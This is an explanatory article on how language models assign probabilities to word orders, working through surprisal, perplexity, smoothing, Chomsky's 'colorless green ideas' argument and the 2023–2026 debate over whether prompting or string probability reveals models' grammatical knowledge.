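# Word order and next-word prediction: what improbable word sequences show about language models

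## How does a language model give a probability to an order of words?

A language model is a computer system that has learned from large amounts of text to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text, based on the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models and write by picking one piece after another according to those probabilities. These probabilities also determine the probability of any whole sequence of words, including sequences that nobody would write. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk". A language model should give this a far higher probability than the same words in the order "on guys all I of notice sidewalk three a sudden standing the".

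When two sequences contain the same words in different orders, any difference in their probabilities must come from the arrangement. Researchers compare common orders with rare or wrong ones, such as "a glass of cold water" with "a glass of water cold", to find out what a model has learned about how words combine. One view is that improbable orders show that models rely on surface statistics, meaning counts of which words occur next to or near which others, without reference to structure or meaning. A rival view is that a model that had learned the right order would also give the wrong one a low probability. Deciding between these views requires some idea of where the probabilities come from.

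### Tokens and training

A language model reads and predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most developers obtain their tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, apply it to the string "abcababc". Replacing the most common pair, "ab", with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On internet text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Common words usually become single tokens, while a rare word may take several. The examples below treat every word as one token.

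At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In another example from Jurafsky and Martin, "blue" or "clear" should get a large share of the probability after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and "refrigerator" should get almost none.

During training, a program takes a passage of real text and, at every position, finds the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is zero if the probability was 1 and large if the probability was close to 0. The program then slightly changes the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to lower the total penalty, called the cross-entropy loss. If "large" follows "the" in 2 of every 1,000 cases, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "large" a probability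 of 0.002 after "the". *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes the effect of training as making each future token as predictable as possible given the past. The training text for the Llama 3 models ran to about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues.

This procedure never labels a sequence as wrong. "Wooden large box" gets a low probability only because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1, so the more probability a model gives to the continuations people write, the less is left for the others.

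Many models then go through a second phase of training, instruction tuning, which adapts their behaviour to what people want from an assistant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning does, because that phase of training is much longer, but they did not analyse instruction tuning. For experiments on word order, instruction tuning is mostly a nuisance, because it makes the model's probabilities worse estimates of how likely words are in ordinary text.

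### Why predicting one word at a time is not a restriction

To get from next-word probabilities to the probability of a whole sequence, one multiplies:

P(w1...wn) = P(w1) × P(w2|w1) × ... × P(wn|w1...wn-1)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule, which is exact and makes no assumptions about language. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given that one. The formula applies this rule repeatedly, splitting off the last word each time until only the first remains.

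By the chain rule, any set of probabilities over whole sequences can be written as next-word probabilities, however far apart the words that depend on each other are. Predicting one word at a time therefore does not in itself prevent a system from taking account of a whole sentence. Suppose a toy language contains only two phrases, "large wooden box", which makes up 99% of everything said, and "wooden large box", which makes up the other 1%. A next-word predictor for this language gives a probability of 0.99 to "large" and 0.01 to "wooden" as the first word, and a probability of 1 to each word after that. It reproduces the preference between the two orders exactly, and the whole difference in probability comes from the first word, before any word is out of order.

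The chain rule does not guarantee that a real model gets each factor right. The model has to estimate the factors from a finite amount of text, using the same parameters at every position and a limited amount of preceding text (4,096 tokens, or several pages, for Llama 2). If a model cannot handle some word order, the cause is these estimates, not the left-to-right format. The formula also describes only models that work from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer alternative, process whole stretches of text at once and do not use this factorisation.

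### A worked example

The phrases "the large wooden box" and "the wooden large box" both start with "the", so its probability cancels out when we compare them, and only the three later words matter. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Word | "the large wooden box" | "the wooden large box" |
|---|---|---|
| first adjective, given "the" | 0.002 (9.0 bits) | 0.001 (10.0 bits) |
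| second adjective, given the words before it | 0.01 (6.6 bits) | 0.0005 (11.0 bits) |
| "box", given the words before it | 0.05 (4.3 bits) | 0.02 (5.6 bits) |
| product of the three | 0.000001 (19.9 bits) | 0.00000001 (26.6 bits) |

The usual order comes out 100 times as probable as the unusual one.

Products like these soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so in practice programs work with the logarithm of the probability, or log probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log probability of a sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The figures in bits are surprisals. A word's surprisal is its negative log probability in its context, so less expected words have higher surprisals. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means half the probability. A word that is 100 times less probable than another has a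 surprisal about 6.6 bits higher.

Of those 6.6 bits, 4.3 come from the second adjective, 1.3 from "box" and the remaining 1 from the first adjective. The first adjective breaks no rule of order, since "the wooden" is good English, but in this example it is rarer than "the large". So a difference between two orders can include effects that have little to do with order, and measuring only the word that seems out of place gives a different number from adding up the whole phrase.

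The third measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text on average. For a text of n tokens, it is the nth root of 1 divided by the text's probability. Taking the root makes long and short texts comparable. For the three words here, perplexity is 100 in the usual order and about 464 in the unusual one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three colour words, all equally likely at every point, where a model with the right probabilities has a perplexity of exactly 3. Similarly, a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a choice among 100 equally likely words at each step.

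Some researchers apply the term "perplexity" to single tokens. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines a token's perplexity as 1 divided by its probability, so surprisal is the logarithm of perplexity. In the table, moving the second adjective into the wrong order cuts its probability from 0.01 to 0.0005, which raises its perplexity from 100 to 2,000. A fall from 0.2 to 0.01 would raise perplexity only from 5 to 100. Both falls are by a factor of 20 and add 4.3 bits of surprisal. Token perplexity magnifies changes among very improbable words, which is why the paper uses it. Surprisal changes by the same amount for equal ratios and can be summed along the sentence, so it suits comparisons of whole phrases better.

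None of these probabilities can identify a mistake on its own. In this example, an ordinary phrase has a probability of one in a million, and adding words would lower it further. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in only one respect, usually one correct and one incorrect. As Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, the purpose is to isolate one contrast and cancel out other influences on probability, such as length and the frequency of the individual words. Two orders of the same words always match in length and word frequency, but they can still differ in how likely anyone is to want to say what they mean.

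### Counted sequences and similar words

The simplest language models get their probabilities by counting. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words, two for a bigram and three for a trigram. A bigram model estimates the probability of a word from the one word before it, by dividing the number of times the pair occurs by the number of times its first word occurs. Jurafsky and Martin give an example based on 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. In those sentences, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so P(want|i) is 0.33. Multiplying the bigram probabilities for "i want english food" gives the sentence a probability of 0.000031.

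Counts of this sort predict words surprisingly well. Jurafsky and Martin also built models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word as well lowered the perplexity to 170, and using the two preceding words lowered it to 109. Even a bigram model, which has no explicit rules of grammar, is therefore sensitive to word order.

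A text usually contains only a small fraction of the possible word pairs. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows 844 million different pairs. Even if Shakespeare had never used the same pair twice, his works could contain only about one in a thousand of them. A plain count gives all the others a probability of zero, and a single zero in the product gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. The standard remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability from the sequences that occurred and gives it to those that did not. The crudest version adds one to every count. This makes unseen pairs possible, but in the restaurant data it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. It also treats unseen pairs alike, so "ruby slippers" and "ruby of" get the same probability if neither appears in the text.

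A neural network can do better because it does not treat words as unrelated symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and words used in similar ways can end up with similar vectors. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) proposed this in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* because n-gram models generalise only by joining short sequences they have seen. In their example, training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should help a model with similar sentences missing from its training text, because what it learns about cats and bedrooms should carry over to dogs and kitchens. However, Baptista and colleagues note that nothing in current training ensures that synonyms receive similar vectors, and a rare word may not even have the same number of tokens as its synonym.

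### Chomsky's sentence

The difference between counting and generalising matters for judging a well-known argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. His 1956 paper *Three Models for the Description of Language* compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky argued that probably no two neighbouring words in either sequence had ever occurred together, so a model built on the frequencies of word sequences must treat the two alike. In the words of his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*, which repeats the argument, they will be "ruled out on identical grounds". Yet English speakers recognise the first as a grammatical, if nonsensical, sentence and read the second aloud as a list of unrelated words. Chomsky concluded that the frequency of a sequence can shed no light on grammar, and that longer n-grams would not help,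 because they rule out more and more grammatical sentences that the model has no example of.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, traced the gap in Chomsky's argument to the inference that word sequences never seen before are equally improbable. That inference holds for raw counts, but smoothing methods that avoid it already existed when Chomsky wrote. Pereira then tested a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before, using 16 hidden classes. The previous word gives a probability for each class, each class gives a probability for each next word, and the model sums over the classes. The model learned the classes itself from newspaper text, and they let it estimate probabilities for word pairs that never appeared there. It made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal, a difference of about 17.6 bits.

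This refutes the claim that no statistical model can tell the two apart. It is also a reason to doubt that such a success proves grammatical knowledge, because Pereira's model conditions on only one previous word. Chomsky's 1956 paper contains a harder challenge, which Pereira's calculation doesn't address. In "The man who said that ... is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", but a clause of any length can come between them, with further clauses nested inside it. No model that conditions on one previous word can capture that agreement. Present-day models condition on thousands of tokens, so they at least have the information available.

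Chomsky's own sentence is no longer a useful test. It has been in textbooks for decades, so it may well appear word for word in the internet text a model was trained on.

### What "shallow" could mean

A language model could arrive at its probabilities in three main ways. It might rely on stored counts of sequences, as an n-gram model does. It might generalise from similar words, as Pereira's classes and Bengio's vectors allow. Or it might have learned a rule about structure or meaning, for instance that an adjective of size comes before an adjective of material. Critics who call a model shallow are making a claim about which of these it does, and they would be wrong if it had learned such a rule.

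Stored counts of word pairs, generalisation from similar words, and a rule about meaning can all produce a preference for "large wooden box". They differ on phrases that the training text lacks. Suppose it contains neither "enormous bakelite" nor "bakelite enormous". Stored counts then give no reason to favour either order. Generalisation from similar words favours "enormous bakelite" if the model's vectors place "enormous" near "large" and "bakelite" near "wooden". A rule that puts size before material gives the same answer, and would do so even for a made-up word that the current text has only just introduced as the name of a material. A rule about meaning should also allow the reverse order in some contexts. For example, someone with several large boxes, one of them wooden, might reasonably ask for "the wooden large box".

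There is no sharp line between generalising from similar words and following a rule. If one of Pereira's classes consisted of adjectives and another of nouns, a high probability of moving from the first to the second would amount to a rough rule that adjectives precede nouns. The thesis is much easier to defend if this counts as surface statistics, because the classes come only from neighbouring words, than if the term is reserved for stored sequences. On either definition, a low probability for "wooden large box" is not enough to establish the thesis, since a table of counts and a rule of grammar would both produce it.

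## What can a sentence's probability say about whether its word order is correct?

A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it, whether or not anyone is likely to say it. Researchers test whether a language model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in two ways. They can prompt it with a question such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and record the answer, or they can compute the probability that the model assigns to the sentence itself. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions on the same sentences, and linguists have argued since 2023 about which to trust.

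### Prompting against probability

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) ran a prompting experiment with 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight phenomena, two of which concern word order (adjective order and adverb order), with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The researchers gave every sentence ten times to each of three OpenAI models, davinci2 and davinci3 (both versions of GPT-3) and ChatGPT, for a total of 2,400 answers. They also recruited 80 native speakers, each of whom judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon ten times.

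The models answered correctly 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time overall, and davinci3 did so 89.1% of the time, so it was almost always right about grammatical sentences and almost always wrong about ungrammatical ones. No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When a model was asked the same question ten times, an average of 1.84 answers went against the majority. People were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences, and unlike the models, they became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

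This conclusion assumes that if a model has learned a distinction, its answers to questions about that distinction will reflect it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had questioned that assumption. To find out whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the same words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but a real model may not.

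Hu and Levy compared the direct method with three kinds of prompt on three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. They had the models predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. The tests of grammar used 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method nearly always gave the best results, and the prompted answers agreed less with the direct method the further the task was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a generalisation. They did not test chat models or put worked examples in the prompts, and either might have narrowed the gap.

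Dentella and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They wrote that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, then nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. That is a good reply to someone who explains away every failure, but it is less effective against Hu and Levy, who proposed a specific alternative test that a model could also fail.

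Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the disputed sentences by comparing the probability of each with that of a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where clauses sit inside other clauses, and people scored only 47.1% on that. The difference in surprisal within a pair also predicted how many people had accepted the sentence, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

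Hu and colleagues also disputed some of the labels. For example, 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as having the wrong adverb order. The original comparison was uneven because people had to press one of two keys while the models replied freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same prompt as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people.

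Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this replaced one question with another. They argued that people judge sentences one at a time, and that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, regardless of what it is compared with. If surprisal were informative about grammar, they reasoned, some level of surprisal should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best dividing line they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as prompting had achieved.

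Part of this failure comes from length, since each extra word adds to a sentence's total surprisal. The material includes a grammatical 26-word sentence about an ancient manuscript, a grad student and a card catalogue, and a six-word sentence, "Gary still perhaps drives to work", that counts as ungrammatical. The long sentence will almost certainly have the higher total in any model, so no threshold can classify both correctly. One would therefore expect to find no working threshold whether a model has learned no grammar or a lot of it.

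Leivada and colleagues also objected that Hu and colleagues had correlated human judgments with model probabilities, although Hu and Levy had warned that answers and probabilities are different things. This objection seems weak, since two measurements can be correlated without being of the same kind. Leivada and colleagues also criticized how one reply was coded. A model instructed to reply with C for "correct" or N for "not correct" wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct answer. That decision is hard to defend, but such replies would have to be common to explain why GPT-4 outscored people.

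### Prompting newer models

Prompting does not always give results as poor as those of 2023. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports how GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model rated 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences. Both models typically gave grammatical sentences a 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones a 1 or 2. GPT-4 was right on every English set that tested inversion, where a verb comes before its subject, and on 78% of the Norwegian ones. It did worse on questions where one question word belongs to two joined clauses, as in "What did Mary buy and John sell?", scoring 83% in English and 29% in Norwegian.

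Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to answer questions. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a base model, trained only on next-word prediction, appears unable to give explicit judgments of grammar, even though its surprisals distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The ability appears after further training on as few as about 15,000 examples of instructions and responses, none of them about grammaticality. Those examples probably did not teach the model English grammar.

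Even after such training, some of the gap remains. Song and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), used both methods on the same English pairs and found that chat-trained models failed to express grammatical distinctions that their probabilities contained. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-E4B, a small recent model, on pairs made of common words. The model assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence in 78.3% of pairs. When White and Arase instead asked about each sentence separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes", the correct sentence scored higher in 56.4% of pairs. A general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the difference, because it would affect both sentences in a pair.

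So prompting can show that a model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. Prompting is also the only method available for some models. OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models in 2023, as Hu and Levy noted at the time.

Callegari and Simonsen (2026) argue in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* that tests of human linguistic competence can measure how language models behave but cannot support conclusions about the models' competence. Linguists developed these tests to study competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, as distinct from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Language models learn language differently from people and, in Callegari and Simonsen's view, have no competence in the human sense. They liken the difference to that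 between birds and aeroplanes, which fly in fundamentally different ways.

Hu and Levy had suggested keeping the distinction by treating a model's probabilities over sentences as its competence and its prompted answers as its performance. Callegari and Simonsen could reject this, since it is only a definition. But their argument counts against both sides of the 2023–24 exchange, because if it is right, neither high nor low scores can show whether a model has human competence. Their argument does not affect the narrower question of whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct word order, and why. Biologists who study animal minds have long worked on behavioural questions like this, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* collects several proposals to borrow their methods for AI.

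### Messages and errors

To judge what a probability shows about word order, one needs some account of how sentences get their probabilities. Hu and colleagues, in their paper on string probability, start from the people who produce the text. Someone has a message to convey, and then puts it into words either correctly or with an error. The probability of a string of words s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s|m,g) × P(g|m) × P(m)

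where the sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g. P(m) is the message probability, meaning how likely anyone is to want to say this, whatever words they use. The variable g is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of the language and 0 if the speaker makes an error, so P(g|m) is the chance of each for that message. P(s|m,g) is the chance that this exact string comes out. A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical if it can only arise through error.

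The framework also needs an error model, which describes how wrong strings arise. Hu and colleagues assume that errors are rare and that a wrong string usually resembles the correct one. Each additional error multiplies the probability by roughly ε/K, where ε is the small chance of making an error and K is the number of errors possible at that point. A string two errors away from the correct wording is therefore much less probable than one that is one error away.

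Their example uses the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The other five can only be errors. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a higher surprisal to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge". The invented numbers below illustrate how this can happen even if a model has learned the grammar. In them, one in every thousand attempts to say "The moon emerges" comes out as "The moon emerge".

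| String | How it arises | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The moon emerges" | common message, correct wording | 10⁻⁶ | 19.9 bits |
| "The moon emerge" | the same message (10⁻⁶) with an error (10⁻³) | 10⁻⁹ | 29.9 bits |
| "The moons emerge" | rare message, correct wording | 10⁻¹⁰ | 33.2 bits |

People on Earth rarely mention several moons emerging, so an incorrect version of a common message can be ten times as probable as a correct version of a rare one. A model that gave the incorrect string the lower probability here would be a worse model of the text that people write. Hu and colleagues make the same point with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

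A fair comparison has to hold the message constant. Hu and colleagues define a meaning-matched pair as a grammatical string that correctly expresses a message and an ungrammatical string that is almost certainly a failed attempt at the same message. The pair is minimal if the ungrammatical string contains only one error. In the moon example, they pair each of the three correct strings with each of the five wrong ones and count 15 meaning-matched pairs, seven of which are minimal.

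The formal definition is stricter than this count suggests. Each of the five wrong strings can belong to at most one meaning-matched pair, because a string cannot almost certainly be a failed attempt at more than one message. With the numbers above, "The moon emerge" is 10,000 times as likely to come from the singular message as from the plural one. It should therefore be paired with "The moon emerges", which is 1,000 times as probable.

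In a properly matched pair, the log probability of the correct string is approximately log P(m), where m is the intended message. The log probability of the wrong string is approximately log P(m) plus the log of the error probability and a constant. Subtracting one from the other cancels log P(m) and leaves only the terms for the error. Two orders of the same words often make a good matched pair. For example, someone who writes "a glass of water cold" was almost certainly trying to write "a glass of cold water".

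### Testing the account

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two models for each language, ranging from versions of GPT-2 with roughly 100 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion.

They first predicted that the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences would rise and fall together across pairs, because both depend on the message. If only grammar mattered, all the incorrect sentences would have similar, very low probabilities. They also expected the correlation to be weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. They measured this difference by using a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector and taking the distance between the two vectors. The correlation was strong in both languages and generally fell as the distance grew.

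This result supports the account of where probabilities come from, but it provides little evidence about grammar. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so even a bigram model would probably give them correlated probabilities. Pairs that differ more in meaning tend to share fewer words, which would weaken the correlation in a bigram model too.

The next prediction concerned acceptability, or how natural people judge a sentence to be. If the message's contribution cancels out within a pair, the difference in log probability should correlate with the difference in people's ratings. Hu and colleagues took English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, using ratings that earlier researchers had collected on a seven-point scale. They left out the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most, including one that matched a sentence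 about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The differences correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened as the meanings moved apart, as the framework predicts, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied too little in distance, that Chinese speakers' ratings reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model used to measure meaning was poor. They did not test these explanations, so only the English results support the predicted weakening.

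The last prediction bears on the threshold that Leivada and colleagues asked for. Probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up and all the sentences pooled. If an error happens once in a thousand attempts, a correct sentence is about 10 bits more probable than a version of the same message with that error. But the probabilities of different messages can differ by much more than that. Suppose that, measured in bits, message probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 bits. A randomly chosen correct sentence would then be more probable than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 bits, the figure falls to 64%, even though an error lowers a sentence's probability by the same amount.

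This percentage is called the area under the curve (AUC), and it runs from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. Hu and colleagues measured it on five English collections, using plain probability and four adjusted scores, and it never exceeded 0.75. When they compared the two sentences in each pair, the same models scored the correct one higher about 80% of the time.

The poor separation counts against the claim that a probability must come with a threshold to be useful. Evidence that the models have learned grammar has to come from the pairs, because a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. The models' 80% accuracy on the pairs is well short of perfect, although some of the errors may be due to flaws in the pairs.

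### Correcting for length and rare words

Some researchers have tried to rescue the single-sentence judgment by adjusting the probability. The best-known adjustment is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / n

Here Pᵤ(s) is the probability the sentence would have if its words were drawn independently according to their frequencies, and n is the number of words. Subtracting log Pᵤ(s) compensates for rare words, and dividing by n compensates for length.

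Suppose a correct sentence of ten words has a surprisal of 80 bits, where word frequencies alone would give 110. An incorrect sentence of five words has a surprisal of 50 bits, where frequencies alone would give 55. The incorrect sentence is more probable, since its surprisal is 30 bits lower. SLOR divides the difference between the two figures for each sentence by its length, so the correct sentence scores 3 bits per word and ranks above the incorrect one, which scores 1.

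Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance, so SLOR measures how much the context helps to predict each word. This definition doesn't mention grammar, but the context usually predicts a word badly when the word is in an ungrammatical position.

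In practice the corrections help a little. SLOR and log probability divided by length did best in the pooled tests of Hu and colleagues, within the limit of 0.75. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes earlier work by Lau and colleagues (2017) that compared several such scores with crowdsourced acceptability ratings in several languages. SLOR was the most successful score, and the best model, a recurrent network of an older type than today's systems, reached a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings.

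SLOR corrects a sentence's probability for length and word frequency. Two orders of the same tokens already match on both, so SLOR ranks them exactly as plain probability does. The corrections matter only when comparing sentences with different tokens.

White and Arase tested how well comparing sentences in pairs cancels the effect of rare words. They rebuilt BLiMP, a standard collection of 67 types of English minimal pair, in three versions with common, rare and very rare words. Each version had 1,000 pairs of each type, including items such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" against "these reformist". Sentence probabilities fell steadily as the words became rarer, but accuracy hardly changed. The seven base models lost between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points from the common words to the very rare ones. The losses were larger where the answer depends on a fact about one particular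 word, such as whether a verb can take an object, and smallest or absent where a visible ending marks the contrast. These pairs do not test which of the two patterns holds for an order such as "enormous bakelite box".

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for grammar inside the model instead of in its output. It takes 50,000 ordinary sentences and damages a copy of each by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On collections of sentences with human labels, the probe outperformed probability. Although trained only on English, it also generally outperformed probability in six other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, for example, its AUC for Swedish was 0.83, compared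 with 0.66 for probability. The probe did worse than probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, which suggests that it detects something closer to grammar than to how probable a sentence's message is.

This result weakens the argument that the lack of a probability threshold shows a lack of grammatical knowledge. It does not show that the models use the information when they predict words, because a probe can extract a pattern that does not affect the output. The shuffled sentences, such as "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come", were also much more disordered than a phrase like "wooden large box".

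### When both orders are allowed

The framework's most important assumption for word order is that every message has exactly one correct wording. English violates this assumption. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, and both are correct. Hu and colleagues handle such cases by making the choice of wording part of the message, so the two sentences express different messages with the same meaning. The derivation still holds, but message probability now also includes how often people choose one correct wording over another.

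Even if a model has learned perfectly how much more probable one word order is than another, that ratio doesn't show whether the less common order is a mistake. In the previous section's example, "large wooden box" had a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "wooden large box" 10⁻⁸. One explanation is that there is a single message with a single correct wording, and people get the order wrong about once in a hundred attempts. Another is that both orders are correct and people choose the usual one a hundred times as often. The formula gives the same probabilities in both cases because it multiplies the error probability by the message probability.

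Deciding whether an improbable word order is an error or a permitted choice takes other evidence. If "wooden large box" is permitted, its probability should rise sharply in a text where, as in the earlier example, only one of several large boxes is wooden. If it is an error, such a text should make little difference. Human judgments can also help, but speakers do not always agree. For example, 43% accepted the unusual adverb order. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) identifies the labels for which sentence in a pair is correct as the weak point of the minimal-pair method, because templates often produce pairs whose intended contrast native speakers do not share. Checking the labels with people is slow and expensive, but using language models instead makes the benchmarks easier for language models, as the paper's title states.

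The framework also assumes that the chance of an error does not vary much from one message to another. Hu and colleagues allow that sentences with several nested clauses may be exceptions, and agreement errors seem to be another exception. People often write "The key to the cabinets are on the table", because the plural "cabinets" stands next to the verb. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 makes "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times as probable as the same sentence with "key", a difference of 1.7 bits, compared with 10 bits in the moon example. A mistake that people make often lowers a sentence's probability much less than one they almost never make, although both break a rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that the strength of a preference within a pair can reveal graded aspects of linguistic knowledge. It can, but some of that gradation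 may only reflect how often particular mistakes appear in the training text.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object more generally to comparing sentences in pairs. They accept that models assign higher surprisal to ungrammatical sentences, but compare the method to judging how salty a dish is from people's faces. If every dish is either salty or unsalted, disgusted faces will match the salty ones. But too much oregano can also disgust people, so a disgusted face doesn't show that a dish is salty. Their experiment compared ungrammatical phrases such as "a glass of water cold" with grammatical but odd ones, and the ungrammatical phrases had no distinctive level of surprisal.

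A low probability alone does not show that a sentence contains a mistake. Hu and colleagues do not make that inference, since in their framework a rare message also lowers the probability of a correct sentence. If a model reliably gives a lower probability to the wrong order of the same words, it is responding to the order. The comparison does not show whether the model represents a wrong order as anything other than one more unlikely phrase.

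## Does a misplaced adjective look different to a model from one that makes no sense?

The adjective is in the wrong place in "a glass of water cold", while "a glass of cold laptops" has it in the right place but makes no sense. English speakers can tell that these are different faults, and Leivada and colleagues tested whether a language model's probabilities reflect the difference. They released their experiment in September 2025 and revised it in October 2026, and the figures below come from the revised version.

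### Five versions of one phrase

Each test item has an ordinary control phrase and four variants, with 50 items for each kind of variant. The last column ranks the variants by how improbable Leivada and colleagues expected them to be for a model that had learned the limits of grammar.

| Version | Example | What is wrong | Predicted surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | a glass of cold water | nothing | baseline |
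| Rarer noun | a glass of cold beer | nothing | lowest |
| Pragmatically odd | a glass of cold tears | possible, but a strange thing to want | second lowest |
| Semantically odd | a glass of cold laptops | laptops cannot fill a glass | second highest |
| Misplaced adjective | a glass of water cold | the word order | highest |

The misplaced adjective comes last because Leivada and colleagues regard it as the more impossible of the two, in the sense that the whole sentence is harder to parse, or work out how its words fit together. Someone who reads "John was craving a glass of cold laptops" can still parse it and find some meaning, however absurd. Leivada and colleagues show the difference by adding a second fault of the same kind to each phrase. "John was craving a colorless green glass of cold laptops" is still recognisably a sentence, but "John was craving a of glass water cold" is a list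 of words.

Leivada and colleagues ran the phrases through eight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Four were base models (Pythia 1B, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and Mistral 7B). The other four had further training, including a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers subtracted the control's surprisal from each variant's, then compared the differences statistically, allowing for the frequency and length of the final noun.

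The rarer noun made no reliable difference in any model. All three faulty versions did, and in every model each was at least 7.87 units more surprising than the version with the rarer noun. A gap of 7.87 makes a phrase about 230 times less probable if the units are bits, or about 2,600 times if they are based on the natural logarithm. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was above 1.80 in every case, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

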